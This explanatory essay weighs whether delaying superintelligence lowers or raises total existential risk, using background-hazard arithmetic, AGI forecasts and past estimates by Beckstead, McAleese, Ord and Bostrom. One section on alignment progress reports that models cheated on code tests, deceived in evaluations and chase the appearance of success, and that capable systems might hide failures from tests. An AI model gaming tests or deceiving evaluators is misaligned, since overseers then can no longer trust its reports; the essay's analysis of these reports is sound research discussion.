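# How AI Timelines Interact with Other Existential Risks, and Why the Effect of an Intervention Can Be Uncertain in Sign

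## Why does the arrival date of advanced AI matter for other existential risks?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and artificial intelligence (AI). A sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe, but unlike the other examples, it could also protect people from the rest. Writers on the subject mostly focus on superintelligence (often abbreviated ASI), which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Its arrival date determines how long people have to prepare for it and how long they must face the other risks without its help.

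If governments delayed the first superintelligence by one year, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would have another year to work. But during that year nuclear arsenals would remain in place, biologists would get better at modifying viruses, and humanity would have no superintelligence to help it cope with either danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines this case and observes that most earlier research tried to predict the arrival date, as if it were fixed, and rarely asked which date would be best.

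AI timelines are probability estimates of when AI of a stated level will arrive. Total existential risk is the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe from any source. An intervention's sign is beneficial if it lowers that total and harmful if it raises it, regardless of the size of the effect. The one-year delay lowers AI risk but raises the other risks, so its sign depends on which change is larger, and a single overlooked argument can reverse the conclusion.

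### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates while the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Every year in which countries keep large nuclear arsenals adds some chance of nuclear war, and every year that humanity lives on a single planet adds some chance of a large asteroid strike. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from passing through one event, and the standard example is the first launch of superintelligence. Delaying the launch changes its danger only through what people do in the meantime.

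Some dangers combine both kinds of risk. A new method for building viruses, for example, creates a transition risk when it first appears and a state risk for as long as many people can use it and few can defend against it. The background hazard, λ, is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from all sources other than the launch of superintelligence. Using one number for all these sources makes calculations easier. If λ stays constant, humanity survives a wait of T years with probability (1 − λ)^T. At a λ of 0.1 percent, the probability of catastrophe is about 1 percent over ten years and about 9.5 percent over a hundred years.

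The usual argument assumes that exposure to other existential risks ends when superintelligence is launched. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, total risk would then probably stop rising, either because an existential catastrophe had happened or because an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further risks. The second possibility is a strong assumption. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report by Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes limits on superintelligence. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, these include the speed of light and the time and energy needed to reshape matter. Vaccine factories and asteroid defences would still take time to build, so the other risks would more plausibly decline over some years than vanish at launch.

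### Why survival probabilities multiply

Humanity has to survive every existential risk it meets, so if the risks don't affect each other, its chance of surviving several is the product of its chances of surviving each. Suppose the risk from AI is 40 percent and the risk from engineered pandemics is 20 percent, figures kept deliberately large to make the arithmetic easy to see. The chance of surviving both is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which makes total existential risk 52 percent. Adding the two risks gives 60 percent, which is too high because it counts twice the 8 percent of cases in which both catastrophes would have struck.

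Removing the pandemic risk completely raises survival from 48 to 60 percent. The gain is 12 points rather than the full 20 because in the other 8 points of cases, AI would have ended humanity anyway. If AI risk were 90 percent instead of 40, removing the pandemic risk would raise survival only from 8 to 10 percent. In general, removing a risk of size b while another of size a remains raises survival by b × (1 − a). By the same rule, a high risk of pandemics makes AI safety work less valuable.

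This calculation assumes that the two risks are independent. They might not be, since rivalry between great powers, for example, might make both a careless AI launch and a biological war more likely. Total risk would be 40 percent if the pandemic struck only in worlds that AI would also destroy, and 60 percent if the two never coincided. Multiplication still gives the correct chance of surviving both, provided that the second number is the chance of surviving pandemics *given* that humanity survives AI.

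Put together with the background hazard, this gives the chance of getting through both the wait and the launch:

survival = (1 − λ)^T × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that a launch after T years ends in catastrophe. A delay shrinks the first factor. It raises the second only if people use the time well. The cost of waiting also depends on p: with λ at 0.1 percent, one more year of exposure costs 0.09 points of survival when p is 10 percent, and 0.05 points when p is 50 percent, since many of the worlds that escape a pandemic would then be lost at the launch.

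### How large are the other risks?

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. They are his own judgements of the risks over the following hundred years. They are now partly of historical interest, but much later work starts from them. The right-hand column below spreads each estimate evenly over the century.

| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate, per century | Spread evenly, per year |
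| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | not applicable (transition risk) |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |

At this scale, it matters less whether we multiply or add. The combined risk from AI and engineered pandemics is 13.0 percent if we correctly multiply the chances of surviving each, and 13.3 percent if we add the two risks. Ord already assumes in his AI figure that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the danger, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk if a superintelligence appeared tomorrow.

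The four lower rows imply a background hazard of about 0.036 percent a year, or 1 in 2,800. Engineered pandemics account for roughly 94 percent of it. On Ord's numbers, nuclear war hardly affects the question of timing, at least as a direct cause of existential catastrophe. Spreading the risk evenly across years is a simplification, and probably a poor one for pandemics, because the tools for engineering a virus are likely to be cheaper and more widespread in 2090 than in 2030.

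The one-year delay would thus add about 0.036 percentage points of exposure. By comparison, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that a year of alignment research reduces AI risk by about one percentage point, and describes this estimate as very uncertain.

Ord returned to his list in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, partly because very high emissions now look less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the decay of arms control. Because his original estimates for both risks were so small, neither change affects the background hazard much unless it is very large.

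The yearly hazard depends heavily on whose estimates are used. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median expert gave 3 percent for AI, 1 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.55 percent for nuclear war. The median superforecaster gave 0.38, 0.01 and 0.074 percent. Adding the pathogen and nuclear figures and spreading them over the 78 years gives a yearly hazard of about 0.02 percent for the experts and 0.001 percent for the superforecasters. Some of the difference from Ord's estimate is due to definition, because he, unlike the tournament, also counts a permanent collapse with survivors. Even so, his hazard is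 more than thirty times that of the superforecasters, and there is no record of past human extinctions to check either figure against.

AI researchers' estimates of the AI risk fall between those of the two groups and Ord's. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI leads to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

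### When might advanced AI arrive?

The length of the wait is also unknown, and forecasts of it have changed quickly. Most are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, rather than for superintelligence. In 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cited a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2041 from the forecasting site Metaculus, and a median of 2040 from the researcher Ajeya Cotra for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. As of late 2026, several prominent forecasts fall before 2030.

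Much of the evidence for the shorter dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that doubling rate continued, the horizon would pass a working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years, though this is an extrapolation and not a forecast by METR.

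A computer can check the answers to these tasks, but models have done less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that replaces researchers would have to choose research directions, which is closer to this kind of work than to passing a software test.

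*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that equals only about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. The jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. So a straight line on METR's chart does not mean that the difficulty of the tasks AIs can do has risen steadily.

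Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or eighteen months at METR's pace. A growing gap would matter much more than a constant one, and Naam reports that the gap is growing.

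Forecasters do not all mean the same thing by AGI. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expected full AGI to follow three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he put the probability of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

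Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, expects AGI within two to three years of October 2026, in about 2028 or 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala explains his proposed test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg's intervals would place in the early 2030s. Their forecasts therefore differ by some years, though a reader who saw only the word "AGI" might think they agreed.

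The shortest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They were most influenced by a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by this date. This is a reason to take the estimate seriously, but also to avoid relying too heavily on the same model, refitted within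 weeks, to forecast the following year.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives a much longer forecast. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about machines that could fully automate every *occupation*, they gave a 50 percent date of 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

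The survey is also three years old, and forecasts of slow progress have proved inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. His result favours the shorter dates for AGI but provides little evidence about how long the step from there to superintelligence would take.

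The step from AGI to superintelligence matters because human-level AI may not be enough to end the exposure to other dangers. *From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to outperform, in almost every field, what tens of thousands of human experts could achieve together in ten years. In one simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, cited by Lifland and colleagues, the step takes around a year if AI can keep improving its own software without much more hardware. If it cannot, superintelligence could arrive well after AGI.

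Under Ord's background hazard, the chance of some other existential catastrophe before superintelligence arrives would be about 0.1 percent if it arrived in 2029, about 0.75 percent if it arrived in 2047, and about 3.2 percent if it arrived in 2116. Under the superforecasters' hazard, the chance would be only about 0.1 percent even for arrival in 2116. The disagreement about dates (3 years against 90) and the disagreement about the yearly hazard each change the risk by a factor of roughly thirty.

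## Would delaying superintelligence lower or raise total existential risk?

Whether delaying superintelligence lowers total existential risk depends on how large the background risk from other sources is, how dangerous a launch would be, and how quickly that danger falls during the delay.

### When is another year worth the wait?

Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives to time t without launching a superintelligence, and let r(t) be the chance that a launch at time t ends in existential catastrophe. If a safe launch ends all further risk, the chance of long-run survival is

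P(t) = S(t) × (1 − r(t))

Writing the launch risk as r(t), instead of as a fixed number p, allows it to change while people wait. With a constant hazard, S shrinks at the rate λ, so S′ = −λS, where the prime stands for the yearly rate of change. Differentiating P gives

P′ = S × [−r′ − λ(1 − r)]

S is always positive, so waiting improves the chance of survival as long as the bracket is positive, which means

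−r′ / (1 − r) > λ

Here −r′ is the yearly fall in launch risk, and 1 − r is the chance of a safe launch. The left-hand side is therefore the proportion by which a year of waiting raises that chance. Humanity should wait while that proportion is larger than the yearly hazard.

Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk and another year of work would cut it to 19 percent. The chance of a safe launch would rise from 80 to 81 percent, a relative improvement of 1.25 percent. Waiting the year is worthwhile unless the background hazard is above 1.25 percent a year. Ord's estimates for the known risks put it at about 0.036 percent.

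This condition can be misleading because it considers only the next step. Suppose alignment research makes no progress for nine years, then cuts the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent in the tenth. Someone who applied the condition year by year would launch immediately, because the next year brings no improvement. But with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting the full ten years raises the chance of survival from 80 to 89 percent.

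To calculate an actual launch date, we need to assume a path for r. If the launch risk falls exponentially at rate k, then r(t) = r₀e^(−kt), where r₀ is the risk of launching today, and −r′ = kr. Waiting then helps while kr > λ(1 − r), which is the same as saying that r is still above

r* = λ / (k + λ)

So r* is the largest launch risk that humanity should accept. Reducing the risk from r₀ to r* takes ln(r₀/r*)/k years. If k is 10 percent a year and λ is 0.1 percent, r* is about 1 percent. If λ is 1 percent instead, r* is about 9 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is about 39 years with the lower hazard and 17 years with the higher one.

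The table below varies both rates. Each cell gives the threshold r*, followed by the wait from a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in launch risk, k | λ = 0.036% (Ord) | λ = 0.1% | λ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.5%, 267 years | 9.1%, 170 years | 50%, no wait |
| 2% | 1.8%, 167 years | 4.8%, 118 years | 33%, 20 years |
| 5% | 0.7%, 85 years | 2.0%, 65 years | 17%, 22 years |
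| 10% | 0.4%, 49 years | 1.0%, 39 years | 9%, 17 years |
| 20% | 0.2%, 28 years | 0.5%, 23 years | 5%, 12 years |
| 50% | 0.07%, 13 years | 0.2%, 11 years | 2%, 6 years |

Faster safety progress always lowers the risk that humanity should accept, but it doesn't always lengthen the wait. With a hazard of 1 percent, the best wait is zero if the rate of safety progress, k, is 1 percent, a little over 20 years if k is between 2 and 5 percent, and only 6 years if k is 50 percent. The longest delays make sense when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify the exposure to the hazard, because very fast progress soon finishes the safety work.

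Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. With k at 10 percent and λ at 0.1 percent, the chance of survival is 50 percent with an immediate launch, 81 percent with a ten-year delay, and 95 percent with a 39-year delay. If humanity waited 39 years believing λ was 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent, its chance of survival would be 67 percent. That is less than the 77 percent from launching after 17 years, but still more than the 50 percent from launching immediately.

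However r changes over time, there is also a limit to how long a delay can improve the chance of survival. Even if waiting reduced the launch risk to zero, humanity would still have to survive the wait, which has probability e^(−λt). If that is smaller than 1 − r₀, launching immediately would have been better. With a starting risk of 10 percent, the limit is about 10 years for a hazard of 1 percent a year, and nearly 300 years for Ord's hazard of 0.036 percent a year.

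All of this assumes that only superintelligence can end the background hazard. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving without a launch falls to 37 percent after 1,000 years and below 1 percent after 5,000, so over a long enough period even a very dangerous launch is safer than never launching. That conclusion might not hold if the hazard could decline for other reasons, such as better vaccines or settlements away from Earth. If the hazard began at 0.1 percent a year and shrank by 2 percent of its value every year, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time would be only about 5 percent. Launching today at a risk above 5 percent would be worse than never launching.

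λ might also rise rather than stay constant, since more capable AI could make pandemics or wars more likely before anyone launches a superintelligence. The model measures only whether humanity survives in the long run, so it leaves out people who die of old age or disease during the wait. Bostrom (2026) counts those people and accepts much higher risks of catastrophe.

### An estimate that favoured speed

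In *Differential Technological Development* (2015), a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead asked how much more dangerous AI would have to become for its earlier arrival to do harm on balance. He took his figures from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk organised by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The median participant gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

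Beckstead spread the remaining 14 percentage points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that a safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible once it arrived. Each year of speed-up therefore removes about 0.16 points (14/85) of other risk. To cancel that benefit, the risk from AI would have to rise from 5 percent to about 5.16 percent, a relative increase of 3.3 percent. The relative increase needed to cancel the benefit is 16.5 percent for a five-year speed-up and 33 percent for a ten-year one.

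The calculation does not include an estimate of how much a speed-up would actually raise the risk from AI, because Beckstead could not think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. He instead gave an example in which halving the AI risk, from 5 to 2.5 percent, takes twenty more years of research. Each year of research lost would then add 0.125 percentage points of risk on average. This is less than 0.16, so bringing AI forward would be slightly beneficial.

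That result depends on dividing the 2.5 points equally among the twenty years. If the risk instead fell by a constant proportion each year, and still halved in twenty years, the first year of research would remove about 0.17 points. Delay would then be the better choice for nearly three years, and faster progress would be better after that. Beckstead acknowledged that the analysis becomes much more complicated when the probabilities are not spread evenly, and he concluded overall that the net effect of faster progress was unclear.

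For readers who distrusted the survey, he also worked out the answer for different ratios of AI risk to all other risks combined. The figures below are the relative increases in AI risk, in percent, that would cancel the benefit of a speed-up.

| AI risk : all other risks | 1 year sooner | 5 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 : 1 | 11.76% | 58.82% | 117.65% |
| 0.3 : 1 | 3.92% | 19.61% | 39.22% |
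| 1 : 1 | 1.18% | 5.88% | 11.76% |
| 3 : 1 | 0.39% | 1.96% | 3.92% |
| 10 : 1 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 1.18% |

Framing it this way is useful because people disagree much more about the size of the risks than about their ratio. Ord's background hazard is far higher than the superforecasters', but the ratio of AI risk to the total of the other known risks is about 2.8 in his estimates, 4.5 in theirs, and 1.9 in those of the subject experts in the 2022 tournament. On any of these three sets of numbers, a year's delay lowers total risk if it cuts AI risk by more than about 0.3 to 0.7 percent of its value, so a fall from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would be enough.

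The participants in the 2008 survey are the exception, as they considered AI only about a third as dangerous as all other risks combined. This is the main reason speed looked attractive in Beckstead's calculation. He had little confidence in their estimates and suspected that the survey had attracted people unusually worried about catastrophes in general.

Several of his other reservations matter more now than when he wrote. He pointed out that risks from future technologies are probably small at first and peak later, when the technologies mature. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030, a speed-up removes only years from the early part of the century, so assuming that the risk is spread evenly over the century probably exaggerates the benefit. He also thought that AI might be so distant, and the returns to preparation might diminish so strongly, that losing a year would hardly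 affect how well prepared people were. That was plausible in 2015 but is harder to believe if only a few years remain.

Beckstead also doubted that AI would protect people equally well from every risk. Nuclear weapons might remain very destructive even with safe advanced AI, whereas biological weapons might become much less dangerous. If so, a speed-up would remove less than 0.16 points a year. His model covers only extinction, not lesser catastrophes with lasting effects, and nobody knows which way including those would change the answer.

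### An estimate that favoured delay

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if someone created a superintelligence immediately, in 2022. He thought it might be 90 percent or higher if no alignment work had been done. Since researchers had done some work but not much, he chose 50 percent and called the figure very uncertain.

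McAleese then considered how the risk would change over time. Diminishing returns would slow alignment research down, as people solved the easier problems first. A growing number of researchers would speed it up, and so would the approach of superintelligence, because researchers would become more confident that they were studying the kind of system that would matter. He guessed that these influences would roughly cancel out and the risk would fall steadily by about 1 percentage point a year, which means that solving the alignment problem would take about fifty years.

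Against this fall in AI risk, he first weighed the state risks, which he took from Ord: nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, natural pandemics, and asteroids and similar natural disasters. Together they come to about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly fall in AI risk. If these were the only other dangers, a delay of 1,000 years would add only about 3 percentage points of risk.

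New technologies are a bigger concern. McAleese combined Ord's estimates for this century of the risks from engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks of human origin (1 in 30), and other risks of human origin (1 in 50), and got about 8 percent. Because this is close to Ord's 10 percent for AI, McAleese concluded that it was uncertain whether delay would lower or raise total risk. Delay would lower it if the danger from other technologies was relatively low or falling, and might raise it if that danger was rising or higher than the risk from AI.

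His own numbers support a firmer conclusion. A one-year delay adds only one year of risk from other technologies. Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, or about a twelfth of the 1 point that he expected from a year of alignment research. The two risks can have almost equal totals over a century even if one extra year changes them by very different amounts.

McAleese put the break-even hazard at about 1 percent a year because he gave equal weight to a point of AI risk removed and a point of other risk added. But the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so when the launch risk is 50 percent, a point of background risk lowers survival by only half a point. The break-even hazard is then 2 percent, which is 1 point divided by the 50 percent chance of a safe launch. It falls towards 1 percent as the launch risk approaches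 zero.

The other technologies would reverse the result only if nearly all of their 8 percent risk fell within about four years of the planned launch. This is possible, since a cheap method for making dangerous viruses could appear at any time, but an estimate for the whole century provides little support for concentrating the risk in those years.

The assumption that risk falls by a steady 1 percentage point a year is probably the least convincing part of McAleese's estimate. There is no obvious reason why going from 50 to 49 percent should take as long as going from 2 to 1 percent. If the risk instead fell by 2 percent of its current value each year, it would still drop by about 1 point in the first year but would be around 18 percent after fifty years. The shape of the curve therefore greatly affects how long humanity should wait, but has almost no effect on whether the first year of waiting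 is worthwhile.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The table below puts both estimates on the same scale. The last column shows the background hazard above which another year of waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Estimate | Risk from AI | Yearly fall in AI risk | Background hazard, per year | Break-even hazard, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beckstead's example | 5% | 0.125 points | 0.16% | 0.13% |
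| McAleese's estimate | 50% | 1 point | 0.09% | 2% |

Beckstead and McAleese assumed background hazards that differ by less than a factor of two. They also assumed almost the same rate of safety progress relative to the starting risk from AI, with 2.5 percent of that risk removed each year in Beckstead's example and 2 percent in McAleese's estimate. They differ on how large the starting risk is. If research removes about 2 percent of the starting risk each year, a year of research removes ten times as much risk when the starting risk is ten times as large.

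But the 5 percent is the chance that AI causes human extinction at some point before 2100, including futures in which advanced AI arrives after many decades of preparation or doesn't arrive at all, while the 50 percent is the risk of a launch in 2022. A decision about delay should depend on the risk on the date when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If that date were 2080, something close to Beckstead's figure might be right, but if it is 2030, there will have been little more time to prepare than McAleese imagined. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for delay even if a year of research always removes the same proportion of the risk.

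Suppose that the launch risk falls by 2 percent of its value a year. Someone who puts that risk at 1 percent should accept delay only if the background hazard is below 0.02 percent, so on Ord's figures they should prefer speed. At a 5 percent launch risk, the break-even hazard is about 0.1 percent. Ord's total, including unforeseen and other risks, is about 0.09 percent, so the cases for delay and speed are nearly balanced. At 10 percent, the break-even hazard is 0.22 percent and delay is clearly better. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI down could therefore be between people who agree about pandemics and the pace of research but disagree about whether the launch risk is closer to 1 percent or 10 percent.

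The same arithmetic applies to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent and by spreading power among more companies and countries.

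Suppose a launch in 2030 would carry a 20 percent risk. With Ord's hazard for the known risks, a ten-year delay lowers total existential risk if the launch risk in 2040 is below 19.7 percent. Including his unforeseen and other risks lowers this threshold to 19.3 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the threshold is 11.6 percent, which is much harder to reach but not an absurd goal for ten years of work. If the launch risk fell by 2 percent of its value each year, it would be about 16.4 percent in 2040. Delay would then lower total risk on Ord's figures but raise it with the 1 percent hazard.

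Work other than alignment research could also lower r during those years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, list spreading the benefits of AI and preventing a few people from gaining unprecedented power among the purposes of the slower decade. A permanent dictatorship built on superintelligence could destroy most of humanity's potential without killing anyone, so it also counts toward the launch risk. Preventing one depends more on laws and treaties than on technical work, and progress may be faster or slower than in alignment research.

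On most estimates of the hazard, a delay would need to reduce the launch risk only slightly to lower total risk, so it would usually fail only if the launch risk stayed flat or rose. The launch risk could stay flat if governments slowed safety research as much as everything else, and it could rise if, for example, more companies became able to build a superintelligence during the delay or the countries that agreed to wait began to cheat.

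### How fast is the risk from AI falling?

All the evidence on the yearly fall in launch risk is indirect, because nobody can observe that risk and there is no accepted way to convert progress in alignment into percentage points of r.

The number of people working on the problem is the easiest thing to count. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, which is growth of about 26 percent a year. Non-technical work, which includes policy, had grown from about 100 to 500. The doubling of technical staff is not a good reason to double his estimate of 1 point a year, because he had already assumed that the field would grow and that the extra researchers would make up for the problems getting harder.

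The behaviour of AI models provides evidence about the results of alignment work, not just the effort put into it, but researchers interpret that evidence differently. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Companies had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, and it had not been obvious that the resulting models would stay aligned. Among the early ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations. Leike had been optimistic about alignment since at least 2022, and despite these early signs, he thought by January 2026 that the evidence increasingly supported his optimism.

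Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that current models behave as if they wanted to *appear* successful at their tasks, which is not the same as doing them well. It describes a jumble of motivations that happened to perform well in training, not a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage, and mostly blames poor incentives in reinforcement learning. It still concludes that this kind of misalignment would ultimately be existentially catastrophic if nobody fixed it.

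These positions are partly compatible, because a problem can be both serious and solvable, and companies at least know how to change bad training incentives. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a view between the two. It argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including compliance with the written specifications of their behaviour, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. It adds that models still lack full robustness against people who try to make them misbehave. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate the writer's intuitions and do not plot data.

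The gap between alignment and stakes matters for the question of delay. A company could report better alignment scores every year while r hardly changed, because r concerns a system far more capable than any the company has tested. The scores could also improve mostly because models become more capable, for instance by understanding their instructions better. In that case, a delay that froze capability would lose part of the improvement.

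The best reason to expect a faster fall is that AI has started to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents ten measurable failures to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed, and checked that the models kept their capabilities. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit of the models' behaviour over long conversations.

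This is strong evidence that AI can speed up alignment research on failures that people can already describe and measure. It is less clear whether it speeds up the rest. Researchers may not yet have described the failures that would make a superintelligence catastrophic, or a very capable system might be able to hide them from any test. If the agents mainly help with measurable failures, r would fall faster each year for a while, then more slowly as those failures ran out.

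Even a modestly faster fall in launch risk could settle the close cases. For someone who puts the launch risk at 5 percent, the break-even hazard would rise from about 0.1 percent to 0.21 percent, more than twice Ord's full total, if the launch risk fell by 4 percent of its value each year instead of 2 percent. The acceleration would also make some years of delay more valuable than others, because a year in which researchers can use capable AI agents would reduce the launch risk more than a year before such agents existed.

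## Does it matter when a delay happens and how it is carried out?

A year of delay reduces the launch risk more at some times than at others, and its side effects depend on who waits and who carries on. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) modelled the best time to wait. He counted only the interests of people already alive, and left for later work which date would minimise existential risk. His recommendations are therefore not designed to lower total existential risk, although parts of his model are useful for that purpose.

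### When only people alive today count

Bostrom began with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He supposed that after a safe launch, new medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Accidents and other causes would still kill about 0.07 percent of people a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

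(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If a safe launch added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then added the option of waiting while safety research reduces the launch risk. During the wait, people die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year (1 in 40). Ord's background hazard of 0.036 percent excludes these deaths because humanity survives them, but they are the main danger of delay for someone who hopes to live for centuries. The threshold formula λ/(k + λ) still applies almost unchanged, with 2.5 percent in place of λ. The table compares the two rates, with waits calculated from a starting risk of 50 percent.

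| Yearly fall in launch risk | Acceptable launch risk, λ = 0.036% | Wait | Acceptable launch risk, mortality of 2.5% | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.5% | 266 years | 69% | none |
| 10% | 0.34% | 47 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.05% | 10 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

With a yearly fall of 10 percent, the acceptable launch risk is more than fifty times higher when ordinary deaths count than when they don't. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and pandemics could still disagree this much if one cares about the survival of humanity and the other about the lifespans of people now alive.

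*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also tests other ways of valuing a long life. The rows below show the best delays for a starting risk of 50 percent, each adding an assumption to the one above it.

| What the model counts | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
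| Life after launch twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less in a long life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting favours delay because most of the benefit of a safe launch is centuries away, while the risk of dying at launch is near. Assuming a better life after launch favours speed. These assumptions matter most when safety research is slow, which is also when the launch times the model recommends are riskiest. Under the assumptions in the last row, a launch after 4.4 years would still carry a 48 percent risk of killing everyone.

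### Pausing once the system exists

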